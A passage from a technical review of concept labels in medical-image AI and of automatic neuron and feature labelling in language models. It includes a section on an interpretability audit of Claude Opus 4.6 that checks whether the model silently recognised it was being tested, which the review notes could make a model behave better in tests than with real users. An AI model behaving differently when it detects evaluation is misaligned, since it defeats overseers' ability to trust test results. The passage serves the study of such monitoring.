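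| CBIS-DDSM, masses | 1,695 regions of mammograms | 18 |
| CBIS-DDSM, calcifications | 1,869 regions of mammograms | 14 |
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,417 lung nodules in CT scans | 7 |
| DDR | 757 photographs of the retina | 4 |

DDR contains 13,673 photographs, but only about one in 18 has labels for the lesions that a doctor would use to grade the disease.

Published figures for the hours or fees of expert labeling are scarce, but *Towards improving diagnosis of skin diseases* (2018) describes the process at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Two or more experienced dermatologists review each dermoscopic image. If they disagree, they consult a third, and if the disagreement remains, the case goes to biopsy. This process produces one diagnosis per image, whereas a concept dataset needs many labels per image.

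SkinCon has 3,886 photographs, each labelled for 48 concepts, which makes 186,528 yes-or-no answers. If a dermatologist needed only five seconds for each answer, the labelling would take about 260 hours. Having a second dermatologist label every photograph would double that.

### Searching radiology reports for concepts

Radiologists write down what they see, so a program can extract concepts from their reports with little effort. The public collection MIMIC-CXR-JPG, which pairs chest X-rays with their reports, includes labels from two such programs, CheXpert and NegBio. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) decided not to use these labels in *CoRPA*, citing earlier work that found high false-positive rates because the programs misinterpret context and negation. For example, "evaluate for pneumonia" mentions a disease that the patient may not have.

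False positives do the most damage to rare concepts. In the training set that Rafferty and colleagues built, 1,143 of 28,714 X-rays carry the label "Cancer". If a program found all of these but also wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others, it would add 551 X-rays. About a third of the "Cancer" examples would then come from patients without cancer, and a CAV fitted to them would partly represent something else.

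To get better labels, Rafferty and colleagues wrote their own rules for labeling the reports. A consultant radiologist with more than 15 years of experience read a subset of the reports and picked out phrases that point to six labels, such as "Cancer", "Pneumonia" and "Healthy". With the radiologist's guidance, the team merged the phrases into 17 concepts, including "mass", "nodule" and "adenopathy" (swollen lymph nodes). A program then keeps only the findings and the impression from each report, deletes sentences that begin with a negation or contain a misleading term such as "nipple shadow", and searches the rest for the phrases. Some phrases must match exactly, but for others the words or their synonyms can come in any order, so "enlarged hilus" and "the hilus appears enlarged" count as the same finding.

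They show a report that CheXpert labelled as pneumonia. Their rules skip the negated mentions and label it as cancer because the report describes swollen lymph nodes at the root of the lung. One report isn't enough to establish an error rate, which would require radiologists to examine a sample of the X-rays without seeing the labels and then count the disagreements. In *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) applied a refined version of the rules to 40,083 X-rays, but the two radiologists who checked concepts did so on 150 synthetic X-rays. Disagreements on those images could come from the image generator as well as from the rules.

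Even perfect rules can only recover what the radiologist wrote. If a report doesn't mention a finding, the rules mark it as absent, although the radiologist may have left it out as irrelevant. Some rules are also guesses. "Opacities" can indicate either pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, and the 2025 rules label it as fluid unless the report also mentions something like an infection. But the method needs very little of an expert's time, since one radiologist's list of phrases can label tens of thousands of X-rays.

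Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023), in *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, saved an expert's time without using reports. They worked on capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. After training an image generator on 200,000 unlabelled pictures, they extracted 512 directions along which its output varies. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience then looked at pictures illustrating these directions and helped name the useful ones: mild and severe inflammation, changes in the blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. The expert therefore had to judge directions rather than thousands of pictures. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that a disease can't become a concept if the generator has not learned to generate images of it.

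### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text, so one can ask it whether a concept is present. Patrício and colleagues did this with twelve openly available models, some general and some medical. For each concept, the prompt contains a short description written by ChatGPT and a multiple-choice question with the options "present" and "absent". It can also include up to four example pictures with the correct answers. A retrieval program picks the training pictures most similar to the one being examined. The model then receives its own concept answers and chooses a diagnosis.

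Patrício and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. Guessing gives 50 per cent. They compared the models with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on each collection. CORDA is a collection of chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19.

| Collection | Best vision-language model | Trained bottleneck model |
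|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| SkinCon | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| CORDA | 81.4% | 76.2% |
| DDR | 82.7% | 59.1% |

These results are less impressive than they look. The left column shows the best of twelve models for each collection, and choosing the best model afterwards inflates the method's scores. The baseline was also weak in places. On SkinCon, the bottleneck model's diagnoses had a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than guessing. On DDR, a method designed for retinal disease reached 76.6 per cent for the concepts, much closer to the vision-language model's score.

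Another problem is that no expert supplied the labels for CORDA. Patrício and colleagues took them from a network trained on the CheXpert collection of X-rays. The training labels in CheXpert come from a program that searches radiology reports. The 81.4 per cent therefore measures agreement with another network, which may make the same mistakes.

The method still depends on experts to label its examples. Each question uses at most four, but different pictures need different examples, so the method draws on the whole labelled training set. When Patrício and colleagues cut this set to 10 per cent, the vision-language models still beat the fully trained bottleneck models on every collection except Derm7pt, so experts could label far fewer pictures. It is less clear how much the language model contributes, because a simpler program could copy the concept labels of the most similar pictures, and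 Patrício and colleagues do not list such a program among their baselines.

Without labelled examples, the results are much worse. Ma and Gilhuijs tested two models trained on pairs of medical images and reports, Mammo-CLIP for mammograms and CT-CLIP for chest scans. These models measure how well an image matches a phrase, so they need no labelled examples. Their average AUC for the concepts was around 0.50, no better than guessing. A model may learn from reports what a diseased lung looks like without learning to tell a smooth nodule from a lobed one.

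Rare concepts are hard to detect even with examples. Only four CORDA X-rays show "pleural other", a category for other findings on the lining of the lungs, and none of the twelve models detected it. An expert's time is probably best spent on such rare concepts.

### Labelling a tenth of the patients

Ma and Gilhuijs, at University Medical Center Utrecht, took a third approach. They assumed that a radiologist labels the concepts for only a few patients, but that the diagnosis is known for all patients. They made up for the missing concept labels with general knowledge, for example that a spiculated mass, with spikes radiating from its edge, is more often malignant than a smooth one.

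Their model is a concept bottleneck model with a linear last step. Training minimises the sum

L = L_diag + λ_c L_concept + λ_d L_dist + λ_r L_reg

The first term penalises wrong diagnoses for all patients, and the second penalises wrong concepts for the patients with concept labels. The third, L_dist, applies to patients without concept labels. For each diagnosis, it compares the average predicted value of a concept with the share of cases in which the concept should occur. Suppose 60 per cent of malignant masses are spiculated. If the model's values for "spiculated" average only 0.2 over the unlabelled malignant masses in a batch, L_dist pushes the values up, but it provides no information about which of those masses have spikes.

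General knowledge also sets the starting weights of the last step. For concept k, with y = 1 for malignant, the weight is

w_k = logit P(y = 1 | c_k = 1) − logit P(y = 1 | c_k = 0)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 80 per cent of spiculated masses and 30 per cent of the others are malignant, the weight for "spiculated" starts at 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.24. An ordinary bottleneck model would start from a random number, which could even be negative. The last term, L_reg, gently pulls the weights back towards their starting values.

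Ma and Gilhuijs varied the share of patients with concept labels from none to all. At 10 per cent, the labels cover fewer than 70 of the 691 patients with masses in the training data. The table gives the average AUC for the concepts, first at 10 per cent and then averaged over 0, 5, 10 and 20 per cent.

| Model | Masses | Calcifications | Lung nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10% labelled | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
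| With priors from the data, 10% labelled | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.642 |
| Ordinary, average | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.547 |
| With priors from general radiology, average | 0.681 | 0.726 | 0.626 |
| With priors from the data, average | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.629 |

The second row is the main result, but it relies on more labelling than "10 per cent" suggests. That figure counts only the labels given to the model for individual patients. Ma and Gilhuijs also used concept labels to calculate the priors from the training patients and to choose λ_d. A hospital starting from scratch would not have these extra labels. The fourth row is closer to its situation, because the priors there encode broad associations from radiology. With those priors, the method keeps about three quarters of its gain over the ordinary model for masses and calcifications, and nearly all of it for nodules.

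A more serious problem is that the concept values may not measure the concepts they are named after. Spiculation and malignancy are correlated, so a value that merely repeats the diagnosis will look like a fair detector of spiculation. Suppose half of all masses are malignant, and 60 per cent of the malignant and 10 per cent of the benign ones are spiculated. An output that gives 1 for every malignant mass and 0 for every benign one then has an AUC of 0.77 for "spiculated" without any information about spiculation itself. That is about as high as the average AUCs for masses and calcifications at 10 per cent.

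Two of the results fit this suspicion. Removing the informed starting weights caused the clearest drop in concept AUC, from 0.716 to 0.653 for masses. Ma and Gilhuijs attribute the benefit of these weights to a more stable link between concepts and diagnosis. But if few concepts have labels, much of the training signal comes from the diagnosis term, which trains the model to raise the value for "spiculated" in malignant cases if that concept's weight is positive, and to lower it if the weight is randomly set to a negative number.

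For the second result, Ma and Gilhuijs replaced every wrong concept prediction with the true label and left the last step unchanged. For masses, the AUC of the diagnosis rose only from 0.825 to 0.836. The predicted concept values were almost as useful for the diagnosis as the corrected ones, as would be expected if information about malignancy had leaked into them. Measuring each concept's AUC among malignant masses alone would help to settle whether it had, because these masses all have the same diagnosis, so repeating it would not raise the AUC.

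For lung nodules, the same correction raised the AUC from 0.764 to 0.903. This is weaker evidence for letting doctors correct concepts than it appears, because both the concepts and the malignancy labels in LIDC-IDRI come from radiologists' ratings. Ma and Gilhuijs also excluded nodules with a middling malignancy score. The experiment therefore tests how well radiologists' descriptions of a nodule predict their own opinion of it, at least in clear cases. The predictions might match biopsy results less often.

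### Important concepts that are missing from the picture

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models are attractive for medicine because they offer another way to avoid labeling every image. They start with a trained network and fit a CAV for each concept, using about a hundred examples with the concept and as many without it. An image's position along each CAV is its value for that concept, and a new linear layer computes the class from these values.

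Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether the concepts that such a model presents as important are present in the image. They used photographs of birds rather than medical images because the CUB collection has labels for 112 concepts in every photograph. For each photograph, they multiplied each concept value by its weight for the predicted species and ranked the concepts by the result. The top concept was present in 49 per cent of all test photographs and in 55 per cent of those the model classified correctly. For example, the top concept for an American redstart, which has a black throat, was "white throat".

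Part of this may be an artefact of the ranking. If a concept has a negative value and a negative weight, their product is positive, so the concept's absence counts in favour of the species. "No white throat" would be a sensible reason to identify a redstart, but an explanation that lists only "white throat" will mislead readers.

When concepts were ranked by their values alone, without the weights, the top-ranked concept was present in 84 per cent of photographs. The CAVs therefore detect concepts fairly well, and most of the problems arise when the last layer turns their values into a decision.

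Aysel and colleagues also tested location. They marked the one-twelfth of each picture that contributed most to the top concept and checked whether it contained the centre of the matching body part, such as the throat. It did in 13 per cent of cases, compared with about 8 per cent for a randomly placed region of the same size. Doctors would notice a similar failure with "spiculated margin" only if the explanation also showed which part of the image contributed to the concept.

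### From one hospital to another

Concept vectors from one hospital may not suit another, because scanners, patients and the way doctors write reports differ between hospitals. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, compared vectors from two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. They fitted the vectors to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. Neither collection has concept labels like those in Derm7pt, so they used diseases as concepts, with labels that programs had extracted from the reports.

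For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, they fitted each vector to 250 X-rays with the label and 250 without it. The average cosine between a vector from NIH and one from CheXpert was 0.10, compared with about 0 for random vectors. Vectors from the same collection averaged only 0.27 for NIH and 0.22 for CheXpert, so much of the disagreement comes from the choice of X-rays within a collection.

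Averaging several vectors removes most of this noise. The averaged vectors had a cosine of about 0.97 within each collection and 0.41 between the two, an angle of 66 degrees. These averages show the effect of changing collections much better than the single vectors do. Maksudov and colleagues take the 0.41 as evidence that concept vectors generalise, and the vectors clearly have something in common. But different programs labelled the two collections, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the X-rays and how much from the definition of atelectasis.

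Maksudov and colleagues also used the vectors to change X-rays. They added a vector to an X-ray's code, rebuilt the image, and compared the region that changed with a box around the disease. For an enlarged heart, the overlap was 0.36 with the averaged NIH vector and 0.22 with the CheXpert vector. An existing method, which follows a classifier's gradient instead of a concept vector, scored 0.29. For atelectasis, the two vectors scored only 0.04 and 0.03, and the existing method scored 0.10. Maksudov and colleagues point out that an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, while smaller abnormalities can occur in different parts of the lung, and the autoencoder may not reproduce them well enough.

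Schwinghammer and colleagues had more optimistic results with skin lesions. They trained 48 networks to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, one for each combination of 16 architectures and three datasets from different sources (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK). For each network, they fitted CAVs for eight concepts from the seven-point checklist and calculated TCAV scores, the share of images in which a small step towards the concept raises the score for a class. The TCAV scores differed little between the dataset a network was trained on and the other two, and the researchers conclude that domain shifts have little effect on TCAV explanations.

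The design of the test makes this outcome likely. Schwinghammer and colleagues always derived the CAVs from the same seven-point images and changed only the pictures on which they took the step. They also took the activations from a late layer, just after the last convolution. If the few layers after it are close to linear, a step in a given direction has almost the same effect on every picture, so the TCAV score hardly depends on which pictures they use. If those layers were completely linear, the score would be exactly 0 or 1 for any set of pictures.

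None of the three collections has concept labels, so nobody could check whether the vector for "irregular streaks" still finds irregular streaks in them. On held-out seven-point images, the classifiers behind the CAVs had an average F1 score of 0.705, compared with about 0.5 for random labels. F1 combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of concept examples found. The vectors were thus only moderately good detectors even on images from the collection used to train them. A dermatologist could label a few hundred images from one of the other collections to test whether the vectors transfer, but the study avoided this expense.

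### What clinicians make of the explanations

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image AI. They found 51 studies, with a median of 10 clinicians, and rated about 60 per cent of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Most tested heatmaps, and only six tested concepts.

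The small studies of concept explanations are encouraging. In one, five gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heatmaps. In another, seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations for prostate MRI scored the scans more accurately. Ten radiologists in a separate study found heatmaps unhelpful for the same task, but the contrast is only suggestive because the studies had different designs and few participants.

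*Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of the six studies, involving 46 clinicians at six hospitals. It used a modified concept bottleneck model to give clinicians feedback on their fetal ultrasound scans, with explanations that refer to anatomical landmarks and image quality. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians found these explanations useful in 75 per cent of cases and outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4 per cent. Because the test was prospective and took place in several hospitals, it came much closer to clinical practice than the experiments on Derm7pt or CBIS-DDSM.

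A usefulness rating does not show that an explanation is faithful to the network, meaning that the named concepts determine its output. Clinicians can see whether a landmark is missing from a scan and judge whether being told so helps them, but they can't see how the network reached its verdict. Two systems could both reject a scan and display "landmark missing", the first because the landmark is missing and the second because of the image's brightness. In the second system, a separate detector writes the explanation. Clinicians would rate both explanations equally useful, but the second system could start rejecting good scans on a scanner with different brightness settings.

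A bottleneck model rules out the crudest version of this problem because its last step receives only the concept values. But leakage remains possible, as the mammography results suggest. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing the landmark in the scan. This test doesn't require clinicians, and an explanation could fail it even if every clinician likes the explanation.

Usefulness ratings are also a poor guide to whether explanations improve decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a similar result for ten clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images.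 Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's prediction. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations based on typical example images, but this further change could easily be due to chance.

Neither of these studies used concepts, so concept explanations might do better, but they may also make errors more convincing. In one study in the review, which tested six clinicians, concept scores and explanations based on typical examples raised their confidence in the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by showing clinicians cases that the AI had got wrong. Two of those six found that the explanations helped, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI, such as arguments for and against a diagnosis.

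## Labels written by language models for neurons and learned features

Researchers have language models write the labels because large language models have too many neurons and features for experts or crowd workers to name. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. At one minute per label, one person would need about 5,100 hours to label the neurons and more than 300 working years to label the features.

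### How a language model writes and scores a label

The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023. An engineer runs a corpus, a large collection of text, through the network and records how strongly a unit responds to each token. The passages with the strongest responses go to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the simulator, receives only this description and some further passages, and guesses how strongly the unit responds to each token in them. The score is the correlation between the guesses s and the unit's real activations a:

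score = corr(s, a)

A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The square of the score is the share of the variation in activation that the description can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 per cent.

OpenAI used GPT-4 in both roles and labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A score can be low because the label is bad, because the simulator is bad, or because no short phrase fits the neuron. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neuron responded to them, so the original labels were at least partly at fault.

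A cheaper way to score a label is detection, in which a model uses the description to predict whether the unit is active in each passage, but not how strongly. Labelling has also become cheap. In 2024, the non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, roughly 0.09 and 0.57 cents per feature, labelling 34 million features would cost about $30,000 to $190,000.

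Both kinds of score depend heavily on which passages go into the test. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 passages contains 1,000 about earthquakes, and a unit responds to them like this:

| Response of the unit | Passages | Of these, about earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 50 |
| Weak | 750 | 150 |
| None | 99,200 | 800 |

The explainer receives only passages with strong responses and writes "earthquakes", which is right for all 50 of them. In a detection test with the 50 strongest passages and 50 random ones, the label also predicts about 99 of the 100 responses correctly, because the random passages rarely mention earthquakes and rarely activate the unit. Yet the unit does not respond to 800 of the 1,000 earthquake passages, a false negative rate of 80 per cent, and three quarters of the passages that activate it are about something else.

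Anyone who plans to use the unit as an earthquake detector has to collect passages about earthquakes and count how many activate it. Automatic labelling was supposed to make such concept datasets unnecessary, but this one can be small, and the label at least shows what to collect.

The choice of explainer also affects the label. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the units of language models, shows three labels for one SAE feature of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as the word "jobs" in contexts related to employment, GPT-3.5 Turbo as references to employment and job-related terms, and GPT-4o mini as references to job creation and employment levels. These labels are similar but imply different behavior. For example, the feature should respond to a sentence about unemployed miners that lacks the word "jobs" if the second label is right, but not if the first is. Testing the feature on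 a few invented sentences would be enough to decide between them.

### One unit, several corpora

A label can only mention things that occur in the corpus. For the SAE that contains the "jobs" feature, Neuronpedia lists a corpus of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens will probably be missing, even if it would activate a feature more strongly than any of the passages shown.

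*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) is an early demonstration of this problem. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, and repeated this with several datasets. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset could suggest that it encoded a single simple concept, while its top sentences from another suggested a different concept. Directions that combine several neurons had the same problem. The researchers attributed it partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

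For example, suppose a unit's activation is L + M, where L measures how legal a passage sounds and M how medical it sounds, each from 0 to 1. In a corpus of contracts, M is always near 0, so the top passages are the most legal-sounding ones and the label will be "legal language". In hospital notes, the label would be "medical terms". In a newspaper archive, the top passages would be reports on malpractice suits, with an activation of 2. Each label correctly describes the passages given to the explainer, but none describes how the unit responds to both qualities separately and together.

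The scene classifier neurons whose labels changed from "pool table" to "horse" may be a visual counterpart to this failure. The same remedy helps here, because scoring the label "legal language" on hospital notes would reveal it immediately.

### Features that change with the training run

With SAEs, the features themselves can change between training runs, as well as their labels, because training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs.

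The other 70 per cent may still be correct. One run may produce a feature for dogs where another produces one for large dogs and one for small dogs, and all three may describe the network accurately. But this means a missing feature is weak evidence about the network. An auditor who searches an SAE for a "deception" feature and finds none might have found one in an SAE trained with a different seed.

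*FaithfulSAE* (2025) attributes part of the instability to training SAEs on outside text that is unlike anything the network would produce. It proposes training them on text the network generated, and reports that SAEs trained on text closer to the network's own distribution were more stable across seeds. This may be a good way to find out what a network has learned, but a company that wants to monitor its customers' messages needs features that work on those messages, even if they are unlike the network's own output.

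Good labelling scores don't rule out these problems. SAEs trained on language models with random weights can get average scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models, although a random network has learned nothing. A random network still responds differently to different words, and many simple labels may describe only those differences.

### The dispute over clean neurons

Neurons are part of the network, so everyone who studies it gets the same ones without a second training run. Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

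Confidence in neurons has recently grown again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so explaining a network's computation need not take more neurons than SAE features. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that the field misread its main examples of superposition, including some he had helped publish.

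A well-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V shape is better supported than a phrase devised to fit cats and cars, because it also accounts for the neuron's responses to other objects.

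Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins responding to things related to its original job during training. One neuron started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another, described in a passage of the essay quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters from web addresses, and to some Bengali. The strings contained words with "pr" when decoded, as did the Bengali when translated.

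#### What the percentages count

According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent.

The older figure is almost certainly a count of labels with good scores. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

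| Audit | Units | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | a written label captures over half the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| 2026, GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | the neuron has just one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026, Qwen3-32B | neuron poles, preliminary audits | the pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | roughly 90% |

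The first two rows report different measurements of the same network. A neuron may have one main meaning that GPT-4 failed to put into words in 2023. It may also have a correct label and still fail the older test. Suppose a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, but its activation ranges from 2 to 10 for no obvious reason. A simulator given the right label can predict where the neuron responds but not how strongly, which lowers the score. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so chance is not a serious concern.

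The increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent therefore reflects both better tools and a more lenient criterion, and we can't tell from the two figures alone how much each contributed. Scoring today's labels for the same 500 neurons with the 2023 procedure would separate the two effects. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the larger increase from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which also involves a change of network.

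The audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, counts another unit, the pole. Qwen's neurons can have large positive or large negative activations, and each of these two ends is a pole. In GPT-2, activations hardly go below zero, so each neuron has only one pole worth counting. If a Qwen neuron has one role when its activation is positive and an unrelated role when it is negative, the audit counts two clean poles, although many people would call the neuron polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and the two ends were independent, both ends would be clean in 81 per cent of neurons.

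Cammarata estimates that about 7 per cent more of the poles have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns against taking these numbers too precisely, because they depend on the depth of the layer, on what counts as one thing, and above all on how many weak activations the analyst includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly on passages about the ship, but it also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on text about steam engines. When he looked only at strong activations in small samples, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

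Some of the extra functions that neurons appeared to have were artifacts of the tool. The *Titanic* neuron often responded when the next word was "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text, so it listed these responses as unrelated.

#### Objections and later evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he objects that the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

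The "iy" neuron shows how they differ. Cammarata can explain how "do it yourself" came to share a neuron with "iy", so he doesn't consider the combination arbitrary, though nobody who read the label "iy" would predict a response to "do it yourself". Whether a neuron's meanings are related matters for a theory of how networks learn, but for someone relying on the label, a missing meaning is an error either way. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay makes clear that even the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars.

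Nanda also worries that, while it may be possible to understand part of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Labelling each neuron separately, however well, would not reveal this.

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They address part of the complaint about loose definitions by examining circuits, the connections through which earlier neurons drive a neuron and later ones use its output. They count activations that involve the same connections as one mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This criterion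 relies less on an analyst's sense of whether two passages are about similar things, although someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step. This increased the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by 2.9 per cent, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. But the weak activations still matter somewhat, and the average could hide tasks that depend on them.

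AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time in a comparison with random text.
- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. When activations guessed from the description took the place of strong real ones, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
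- **Writing new text.** Using the descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The detection result is the weakest of these because random text is easy to rule out, as the earthquake example shows. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and, in a rare second mode, to tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would do well against random text even though it leaves out tornadoes. Simulation is a much more demanding test because the description has to predict how strong the response is, and errors are weighted by how much they worsen the model's performance. The invented passages show that the descriptions capture something beyond the sentences they came from, but don't show that the descriptions are complete.

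Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They conclude that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that a short description can cover. This claim is more modest than the essay's title and better supported, but it does not resolve Nanda's concern about combinations of neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence on combinations of neurons. It examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could get a reasonable idea of where to look from their labels, but could not learn what the model knows from any single label.

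They also found that the standard way of labelling misses what one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B does. The neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automatic description of when it responds doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, because the two passages have little in common, yet it has a single, simple effect on the output. Like the *Titanic* neuron that predicted "boat", this case suggests that a label should describe both what a neuron responds to and how it affects the output.

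In about 1 per cent or less of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once. This figure does not count neurons that add one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another, so it does not measure the share of neurons that are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by their automatic descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the output. These detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions are therefore accurate enough to find useful neurons when nobody has labelled any data.

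### Descriptions of a whole activation

A unit's label stays the same in every context, so to interpret a particular activation, an analyst has to read the labels of all the active units and work out what they mean together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Anthropic, 2026) skips this step and has a language model describe the entire activation in ordinary sentences.

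A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text. The reconstructor receives only the text and produces an activation ĥ. Anthropic trains the two together with reinforcement learning, which rewards them when ĥ is close to h. One way to measure closeness is the share of the variance that the reconstruction recovers,

R = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

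where h̄ is the average activation and the sums run over many activations. An SAE works in a similar way but forces the activation through a short list of active features, whereas an NLA forces it through a text. Nobody has to provide examples of correct descriptions.

Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes a rhyming couplet. The description of one of the model's activations shows it planning to end the rhyme with "rabbit" before it has written the line.

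#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors checked, among other things, whether the model recognised that it was being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users.

The technology site Noqta reports that descriptions pointed to awareness of being tested in about 16 per cent of tasks involving destructive code and 26 per cent of prompts from a coding benchmark. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was below 1 per cent. If these rates are right, the verbaliser doesn't add suspicions about tests to everything it describes.

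But the contrast does not prove that Claude held the suspicion. Benchmark prompts have a recognisable style, and a verbaliser might pick up that style from the activation and turn it into a statement about what Claude believes. The comparison would be stronger if the real conversations were coding tasks of similar length and difficulty. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* goes further and says in its headline that models are "faking" their reasoning. Faking requires an intention to mislead, which these descriptions can't establish. There are many harmless reasons why a model might represent something without mentioning it.

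Anthropic presents the findings as case studies and says it corroborated them with independent methods. This is the right precaution because nobody knows what a correct description of Claude's activations would be.

#### Checking a description without a known answer

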